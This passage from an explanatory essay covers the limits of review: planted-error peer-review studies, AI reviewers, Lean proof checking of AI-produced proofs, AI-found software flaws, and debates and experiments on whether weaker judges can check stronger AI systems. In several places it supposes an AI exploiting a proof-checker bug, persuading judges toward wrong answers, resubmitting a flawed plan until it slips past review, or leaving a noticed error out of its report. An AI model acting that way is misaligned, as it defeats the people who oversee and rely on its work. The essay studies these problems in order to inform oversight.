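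The agency was also short of staff. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that it had still not recovered from a mass departure the year before. The 1992 law had combined deadlines with money for more reviewers, but the voucher programme set much shorter deadlines when the agency had just lost many of its reviewers.

The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left in May 2026 (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency had quietly shelved the voucher programme, though the health department maintained that it was continuing.

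It is too early to tell whether these reviews missed anything, and the programme may never include enough drugs to show whether they did. At the corrected rates from the 2008 study, 22 drugs would produce about one severe safety problem after ordinary reviews and about three after rushed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Papers with planted errors

A drug regulator can count only the missed problems that have come to light so far. An editor who plants errors in a paper can calculate the detection rate, the share of the paper's serious flaws that a reviewer finds.

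In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues wrote a manuscript about an imaginary trial of a migraine treatment, with 10 major and 13 minor errors put in deliberately. They sent it to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average these reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

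The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded found an average of two. Neither knowing who had written the paper nor having to sign their reviews changed the number they found.

Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment, published in 2008, with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on peer review, puts the average number of major errors found at 2.58 to 3.0, depending on the paper, or 29 to 33% of them.

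Some of Schroter's reviewers had received training, either in a workshop or through a self-study package, but the training helped only slightly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers and finds no effect on review quality, although the results varied too much to rule one out. In the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers spent 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers spent 109.

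Choosing better-qualified reviewers may not help much either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics did not predict who reviewed well, so credentials may help Goldman's novice less than he might have hoped.

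None of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had, so they don't show whether more time would catch more errors. They may also understate reviewers' ability to find errors. Journal reviewers are mostly unpaid, and one who has found two fatal errors can recommend rejection without listing the other seven.

For the same reason, a paper with nine errors is much easier to reject than a plan with one. If a reviewer has a separate 30% chance of finding each of nine errors, the chance of finding at least one is

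$$1 - 0.7^9 \approx 0.96$$

or 96%. With a single error it is 30%.

### AI reviewers

Researchers have begun to run the same kind of test on AI systems. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes one on 115 papers, each with a single error planted in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system found 27% of the errors. Three others, which ran on a much larger model, found between 15 and 21%. These were open models from the Qwen family, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest systems now available would perform. In some of the failures, the system noted the error while working but left it out of the final review.

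Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested 12 systems. They also gave the systems clean copies to count false alarms. Their own system, Skepthical, looks up cited papers, checks the mathematics with algebra software and runs code to test the numbers. It led on citation errors in astrophysics, but in machine learning it did no better than the best single model. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models already knew the machine learning literature, which would mean that looking up cited papers helps most in fields the reviewer knows less well.

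The choice of errors matters a great deal in tests of review. In one test from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a paper's abstract claims that a program runs 2.5 times as fast while the results still give 2.25. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also uses planted contradictions. A careful reader can find such an error by comparing two pages, without knowing anything about the subject. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) sets a harder task, with 713 errors chosen to undermine a paper's main claims, but these too were inserted into sound papers. The designers of Castle Bravo wrongly assumed that lithium-7 was inert, and they could have written a perfectly consistent report based on that assumption.

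### How much do extra reviewers help?

Suppose that 10% of proposals have a serious flaw, that each reviewer finds it 30% of the time, and that one objection is enough to stop a proposal. Suppose too that sound proposals always pass. Three reviewers who work independently will all miss a flaw with probability $0.7^3$, or 34.3%. The share of approved proposals that are flawed is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.343}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.343} \approx 0.037$$

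or 3.7%. If the three always miss the same flaws, the second and third add nothing, and the share is the same as with one reviewer:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.072$$

or 7.2%. With no review at all it would be 10%.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of the serious flaws are of a kind that nobody in the field would notice, and that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any of the others. The average detection rate is still 30%, but extra reviewers soon stop helping:

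| Reviewers | Flawed share if they work independently | If half the flaws are invisible to all | If all miss the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 7.2% |

Giving one reviewer three times as long probably won't catch three times as many errors, since people who reread their own work tend to repeat their assumptions. In the NuScale review, the boron problem came to light in the third year because the advisory committee asked a different question. An institution with a fixed budget may catch more errors by hiring a second kind of expert than by paying for more hours from the first.

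Adding reviewers also blocks more sound proposals. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound proposals and a single objection is enough to reject one, three independent reviewers will block 14% of them and ten will block 40%. An institution could require two objections before it rejects a proposal, but it would then approve flawed proposals that only one reviewer had caught.

### Rare catastrophes

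These detection rates come from flaws common enough to count. A record of safe approvals says little about a flaw that might cause a disaster once in a million proposals. If each approval carries a chance $p$ of disaster, the chance of $n$ approvals without one is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

For 300 approvals, roughly the number in the drug studies, this falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. A clean record of that length is therefore decent evidence against risks above 1% but very weak evidence against smaller ones. Ruling out a risk of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million approvals.

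A reviewer also can't apply the 30% detection rate from medical papers to a reactor or a collider. Journal reviewers spend about two hours on a paper and expect others to catch what they miss, while the NRC's staff spent 42 months on NuScale. The staff's detection rate might be far higher, but the flaws might also be much harder to find. Even a reliable rate would cover only part of the argument-failure formula. It would help estimate the chance that a flaw has survived the review, but not the chance that the flaw leads to disaster.

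A regulator could test its staff by planting errors in a real application, with the applicant's help, and removing them before the decision. This would show how well the staff find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Drug regulators can learn about other kinds from reports of harm after approval, and then change the label or withdraw the drug. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, the physicists could not have corrected their mistake afterward.

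## Proofs checked by computer: what the check settles and what it leaves open

Reviewers find only about a third of the errors that editors plant in medical papers. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument once someone has written it as a formal proof, in a language that allows no skipped steps. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes this check as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could do it by hand in theory, but there are usually far too many steps.

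### How a proof checker works

Most people would accept that 2 + 2 = 4 without an argument, but a formal proof has to derive it. Write $S(x)$ for the number after $x$, so that 2 is $S(S(0))$. Two rules define addition:

$$x + 0 = x \qquad\qquad x + S(y) = S(x + y)$$

Using the right-hand rule twice and then the left-hand rule once gives

$$2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2))$$

which is 4. At each equals sign, the program only has to compare the symbols with the rules. It needs no idea of what a number is.

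The most popular system among mathematicians for writing such proofs is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users share a library called Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems, so they can cite an old result in a new proof without deriving it again.

People and programs can look for a Lean proof however they like, including by guessing. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small program called the kernel then checks the result. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the proof or know anything about the person or AI system that wrote it. The kernel rejects any step that breaks the rules, so arguing persuasively doesn't help a proposer get a faulty proof accepted.

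### What the reviewer still has to trust

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that people found very few serious bugs of this kind until 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug because that was easier. Breitner had not seen an AI system do this without being asked.

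The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and produced con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. A fault in the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine instructions, could still make the checker give a wrong result. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language, whose compiler probably doesn't have the same fault.

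A proof also depends on its axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. Lean lets users add axioms, so a careless or dishonest author could assume the theorem instead of proving it. Reviewers can catch this easily, because Lean can list every axiom behind a result and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. It is harder to be sure that the standard axioms never contradict each other. The proof behind con-leche assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Mathematicians believe this largely because they have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction.

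The statement of the theorem can cause more trouble than either the checker or the axioms. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, but in Lean those include zero, and

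$$0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$$

The Lean statement is therefore false, but this mistake would do little harm because nobody could prove it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose somebody accidentally wrote a theorem about every number that is both greater than 3 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

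In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that came with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed it did.

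Checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thought the best evidence for the definitions was that Axiom's code had proved the theorem. This makes sense, because a badly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But reviewers are then in the unusual position of trusting the statement largely because of the proof, when the proof is supposed to depend on the statement.

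### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It was about 250 pages long and relied on computer calculations that included about 100,000 optimization problems.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After more than four years, the panel reported that it was 99% certain of the proof's correctness but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published a version of the proof in 2005.

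Hales wanted more than the 99% certainty that would satisfy reviewers in most fields, so in 2003 he started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. He and more than twenty collaborators finished in August 2014, sixteen years after the first announcement. Hales estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and that the formal proof is about 500,000 lines long.

Flyspeck checked a different version of the proof from the one the referees had read. Hales had reorganized the argument during the project, partly by dividing up space differently, and he and his colleagues had published a list of errors in the original, none of them fatal. The referees had been right that the theorem was true and that they had not checked everything.

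AI has made this work much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hales says took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, because AI systems write long proofs. When the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, the first version had about 500,000 lines, and pruning later cut it to about 200,000. But the drop from years to days is large enough that formal checking is no longer limited to the most famous theorems.

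### The abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, more than 500 pages in all, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. It concerns sums $a + b = c$ of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Multiply together the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$, counting each once, and call the result $r$. Usually $c$ is smaller than $r$, but there are exceptions:

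$$5 + 27 = 32 \qquad\qquad r = 2 \times 3 \times 5 = 30$$

The conjecture is that $c$ rarely exceeds $r$ by more than a slight margin. More precisely, for any power $p$ greater than 1, only finitely many sums have $c > r^p$.

Mochizuki had built a new theory to prove the abc conjecture, and few mathematicians could follow it. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists in related fields, spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto. They concluded that the proof of one step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating different copies of an object as the same. A journal published by his institute accepted the papers in 2020 and printed them in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, although it had kept him out of the decision.

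At the end of 2025, a small group, mostly around Mochizuki, still considered the conjecture proved, while most number theorists who had followed the argument did not. An outsider could compare credentials, count supporters or look for conflicts of interest, as Goldman suggests, and would probably side with Scholze and Stix. But none of this would show whether Corollary 3.12 follows from what comes before it.

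A proof checker could answer that question. The abc conjecture takes only a few lines to state, so the two sides would have little to argue about once the kernel had accepted a proof. In 2025 Mochizuki came out in favour of using Lean. But somebody has to translate his papers first and decide what each vague passage means. If the attempt fails, his supporters can blame the translator. Formalization can therefore settle the dispute in Mochizuki's favour much more cleanly than against him.

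### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct.

The zeros of the zeta function control how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all of these zeros have real part exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}$, except the known ones at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on. Mathlib already had a definition of this statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described in a peer-reviewed paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, sixteen months before the proof came out. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that Alpöge therefore could not have adjusted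 the statement to suit his proof.

Nine days before the certification, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI, and the reviewers worked through them. Specialists had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was identical to the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The reviewers ran them on an exported copy that could not execute commands, in case the original code was malicious.

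One of those checkers was con-leche, which Claude had written. Relying on it to catch an error in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been awkward, because Claude could have made the same mistake in both. But Lean's official kernel had checked the proof behind con-leche, and third parties had written several of the other checkers that accepted Alpöge's code, so a shared mistake would have had to get past all of them.

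Nobody could have reviewed the proof this quickly by reading it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page and 2,000 hours a year, reading them would take about ten years. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand in the ordinary way. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems with it. Even if the readers were right, somebody still had to judge each objection.

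From scratch, such a review would take longer than the single day this one took. More than 700 people had contributed to Mathlib since 2017, and Breitner had started the work that led to con-leche only that July. If Alpöge had proved a theorem whose definitions were missing from Mathlib, as with the finite simple groups, the kernel would have run just as quickly, but people would have needed much longer to agree on what the proof established.

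The check also gave mathematicians almost no insight into why the hypothesis is true. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof still needed a definitive written explanation and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution. The missing explanation matters to mathematicians, who want to use the ideas elsewhere, but it matters less to a reviewer who only has to decide whether the theorem is true.

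### What a correct proof meant for encryption

Ten days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with formal proofs in Lean. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some problems about finding points in it seem hard even for a quantum computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based two encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on such problems to protect data once quantum computers can break older systems.

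One of the four papers describes a new quantum attack on the type of lattice these standards use. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), the other three support the security of lattice systems. Rumours had circulated for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older and widely used system.

The Lean check could not settle whether to stop using the standards. Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. Some of those cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 specialists from universities and industry. Two weeks later, on the day the papers came out, CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

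The panel had to work out what the theorem meant at the sizes people actually use. The cost of the attack grows roughly as

$$n^{\,\text{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

where $n$ is the size of each block in the lattice, $k$ is the number of blocks, and $\text{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. For a fixed $k$, this grows much more slowly than the cost of earlier attacks as $n$ increases. But a formula that grows slowly can start from an enormous number. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack takes $2^{n/2}$ operations and a new one takes $n^{125}$:

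| Block size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{1000}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{2048}$ | $2^{1500}$ |

The new attack works easily when $n$ is 4,096 but is useless when it is 256, the value ML-KEM and ML-DSA both keep as they add blocks for more security. CIRG found that the real attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of the standards. These would have to be quantum operations, which take far more resources than ordinary ones. The reviewers themselves used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate the computation it requires.

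On 3 December, three days after publication, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It told organizations to move to the new systems faster and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of what AI can now do. The government had received the drafts on 16 November, so NIST may have had seventeen days to look at them.

Both reviews were fast but settled only part of the question. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon and does not know whether that will make the standards in use easier to break. Anthropic was more confident. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, it said it had tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. No theorem in the four papers rules out a better attack.

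Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no improvement in attacks using ordinary computers. Lean cannot check this finding because it reports the result of a search. Its value depends on where and how hard the company looked. The panel therefore asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

Lean also does not guarantee that the code matches the papers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) makes this point by linking to the project's own list of differences between them. Anyone who wants to rely on a particular claim has to check whether it is on that list.

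CIRG still advised people to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also suggested choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining systems based on different mathematics, and making each system easy to replace. This advice is sensible after a two-week review because it limits the damage if the panel is wrong about lattices.

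Outsiders could examine all of this for themselves, but some findings are kept secret. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies said that they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and that there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not publish the methods because attackers could use them. If formal proofs of these weaknesses exist, the public cannot run a checker on them and has to decide whether to believe the companies and the government.

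### Why a plan is not a theorem

Engineers already use formal proofs for software and computer chips. A proof about anything in the physical world has to start from assumptions about it, and then shows that the plan works if they are all true. As with the collider safety reports, the risk that an assumption is false remains. Suppose a plan depends on ten independent assumptions and each is 99% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is

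$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or nearly 10%. The proof gives no protection in those cases, even if a dozen checkers have accepted it.

Boeing could in principle have proved that MCAS moved the stabilizer exactly as its specification required, and the theorem would have held on both flights that crashed. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. A formal proof that accounted for the pilots would have had to assume some response time, and logic alone could not have determined the right one.

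Materials raise the same difficulty. NuScale might have proved that if the water in the core mixed completely with the water above it, the reactor would stay shut down. But Shanlai Lu and his supervisor at the NRC disagreed about how well the water would mix, and only experiments could settle that.

A rival makes the problem worse, because the proof has to cover everything the rival might do. A computer can check every possibility in chess when few pieces remain, because the rules fix the legal moves, but nobody can list everything an enemy might do in war. A proof that Blue's fleet in Millennium Challenge could survive any attack by enemy warships would have left out Van Riper's speedboats and the missiles he fired from commercial ships. Revising the proof to include them would not have covered any new tactic he devised.

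Even so, writing the formal part of a plan forces the proposer to list the assumptions, and a reviewer who cannot follow the whole plan can then take each one to someone who knows that subject. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested three formally verified pieces of networked software and found 16 bugs. The bugs were in what the proofs took for granted, such as how the software would communicate with the operating system, and in the specifications and checking tools, but not in the logic that had been proved correct. Reviewers of a plan that comes with a formal proof would probably do best to spend most of their time on its assumptions, specifications and checking tools.

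## What changes when the plan comes from an AI system

A plan that an AI system proposes for people to approve and carry out may depend on assumptions that no human expert knows how to judge. AI safety researchers have debated since 2022 whether people could check such a plan at all.

### The dispute over checking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the bleakest view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that once one developer can build an AI capable of killing everyone, several others will be able to within about two years. Someone would therefore have to stop them all by taking a step so large that he calls it a pivotal act. His stand-in example, which he does not recommend, is destroying every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI.

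Nobody knows how to carry out such a step today. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI system found a way, it would be using facts about the world that people don't know. Without those facts, people could not work out everything the plan would do, so they could not tell whether it would save or kill them. A system whose plans they could trace in full would be too weak to help. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because they would not know the physics.

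Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, thinks this is probably wrong. He argues that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and an engineer can test a chip they could never have designed. It is far easier to see that general relativity explains the observations than to come up with the theory.

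John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, answers that this intuition comes from problems people chose because the answers are easy to check. Those problems are the easiest to hand to someone else, so they come to mind first. His counterexample is from programming. A program that eventually stops is easy to write because the author can pick a simple one, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever program arrives, and no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

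Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, makes the same point about shopping. He expects that if he researched almost anything in his house, such as his fridge or flip-flops, he would find avoidable flaws he had never thought to look for. Other buyers don't look for them either, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

In reply to the programming example, Christiano said that a reviewer can send back any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one. He added that a hidden security hole may be very hard to find, but people can usually confirm it once another AI system has pointed it out. He asked for examples of flaws that people would struggle to confirm even after the flaws were pointed out. Wentworth thought that we would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, and mentioned juries, who often cannot tell which lawyer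 is right.

### How the three positions fit the earlier cases

Yudkowsky asks for more than reviewers have ever had. For example, the 1946 analysis of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere left out carbon-14, but a bounding argument only has to rule out the feared outcome. Mathematicians also didn't have to follow the Riemann proof to certify it.

People in the thirteenth century could also have easily checked that Yudkowsky's air conditioner worked, by holding a hand in front of it and feeling the cold air. But they would not have discovered that leaking refrigerant could damage the ozone layer, which modern scientists overlooked for decades. A trial can show that something works long before anyone knows what else it does. His argument is therefore strongest for a plan that acts everywhere at once and cannot be undone, since reviewers could not catch a side effect while it was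 small.

Christiano's point about confirming flaws fits several of the cases. The fault in Fermilab's magnet looked simple once the magnet had burst, and Kent showed the error in the Brookhaven odds with a single line of arithmetic.

Two other cases come close to the counterexample he asked for, though neither involves software. Mochizuki's supporters still deny the gap that Scholze and Stix reported in his proof, and Shanlai Lu and his supervisor could not agree on how well the water in NuScale's reactor would mix. In both cases, specialists disagreed about a flaw that somebody had already pointed out, and a reviewer without their training could hardly have settled the dispute.

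Wentworth's account fits the 737 MAX, where the FAA's engineers had little reason to question Boeing's four-second assumption. But one reader replied to Wentworth that buyers can gain from a purchase without finding every way to improve it. A fridge that wastes some electricity, for example, still keeps food cold. Drug approval works a little like this. About 92% of the drugs in the corrected 2008 study had neither left the market for safety reasons nor received a black-box warning, and regulators could act on the rest once doctors reported harm. With a pivotal act, reviewers would have no such chance to correct a mistake after the harm appeared.

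How far to trust an AI system's plan therefore depends largely on the kind of plan. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but learning whether it is good for people would take years. Wei expects AI to master the tasks that a computer can score within seconds, because developers can easily train a system on them. If so, AI systems will have had the least practice at plans that take years to check, and their success in mathematics would then be weak evidence of how far to trust them on those plans.

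### How an AI proposer differs from a human one

Developers train many AI systems partly on people's ratings, which can reward an answer for being convincing as well as for being right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a single AI adviser argued to a judge for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, so their accuracy fell as the advisers improved.

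Good presentation used to be some evidence of good work, because careful people tended to produce both. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, treats what a reader sees as the sum of quality and polish:

$$s = q + p$$

If AI makes every document look good, readers will learn less about a document's quality from how it looks, and will rely more on the author's reputation. Cunningham thinks AI could also have the opposite effect, by making quality easier to check.

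An AI system can also keep trying. Suppose a reviewer catches a certain flaw 90% of the time, and the system submits 20 versions of a plan that all contain it. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

or 88%. A company can resubmit a plan too, but NuScale needed months for some of its answers and an AI system may need minutes. Reviewers should therefore ask how many versions came before the one in front of them, and keep those they rejected.

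**Liability.** An AI system cannot lose a licence or go to prison, but the company behind it can still pay damages. Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, expects firms to make money by standing behind what their AI produces. He calls this "liability as a service", according to Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. The threat of a lawsuit should make a company more careful about a plan that might cost it a billion dollars, but it adds much less caution when the plan might cause more damage than the company could pay for.

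Goldman's novice could look up an expert's past predictions, but a new AI model has made hardly any, and its predecessor's record may not carry over. Models can also be superseded soon after their results are published. In late October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported how AI models performed on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best, and three weeks later the group published results for their successors.

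Developers can partly make up for this by giving a new model thousands of old problems and comparing its answers with what happened. They could never test a human expert so thoroughly. But the model may have read about the outcomes during training, and no such test exists for kinds of plans that nobody has tried.

**Missing experts.** The novice in Goldman's paper could listen to two experts who disagreed, but there may be no human expert on a plan that combines discoveries from several fields, some of them made by the AI system itself. Experts may also become scarcer. People learn to check work by doing it, and Murray reports Catalini's worry that AI is taking over the junior jobs where they used to learn.

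### Thousands of software flaws

An AI system can also produce more proposals than people have time to review. Since April 2026 Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search important software for security flaws. The people who maintain the software then have to decide whether each reported flaw is real and how to fix it.

AI models have become very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws on one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By October, the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that rate, about 1,000 a month, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found nothing more.

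Each review takes skilled work. Anthropic explains on its disclosure page that six outside security firms reproduce the flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Some confirmed flaws still go unreported because nobody has time to pass them on.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the position on 2 November. The models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic's public list contained 7,349 of them. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained:

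| Status | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

These figures come from a count by VulnCheck, a security company that has criticised the project from early on. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that the total grew by almost 12,000 in the eight weeks before 2 November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

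The list probably understates the number of repairs. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and VulnCheck itself found 442 published flaws credited to the company, about twice the number marked as fixed. The list also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products without announcing them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers.

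Many of the reports may also be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, he rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings people reviewed were real. The two rates are hard to compare because Anthropic's includes flaws that somebody had already reported, and Stenberg's comes from a single project.

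Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Fixing a serious flaw took about two weeks on average. A maintainer who falls behind may ignore a report of a real flaw, which is a false rejection, and attackers may find the flaw before it is fixed.

Software should be a favourable case for Christiano's view, because a reviewer can often confirm a reported flaw by running the program, without waiting years or risking a disaster. The queue of reports still grew, because checking 30,000 of them is hard even when each takes one skilled person only a few hours. There would presumably be fewer plans to change the climate or the economy, but each would take far longer to check.

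### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers have tried to help people and weaker AI systems judge stronger ones. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. If one debater misleads the judge, the other has a reason to expose it and the ability to do so, much like a rival weapons laboratory.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of them started with a mistaken view of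 the topic.

The debates raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The best results came from groups whose members' votes had different weights, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly beat the lone adviser, but people who had read a debate were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten, compared with five for a coin toss. No institution could approve a dangerous plan with that error rate. These were members of the public reading short texts, though, and a committee with months to ask questions might do much better.

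Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss the question. When the panel members were alike, minorities with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than minorities with the wrong answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. One AI system proposed a solution, a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions.

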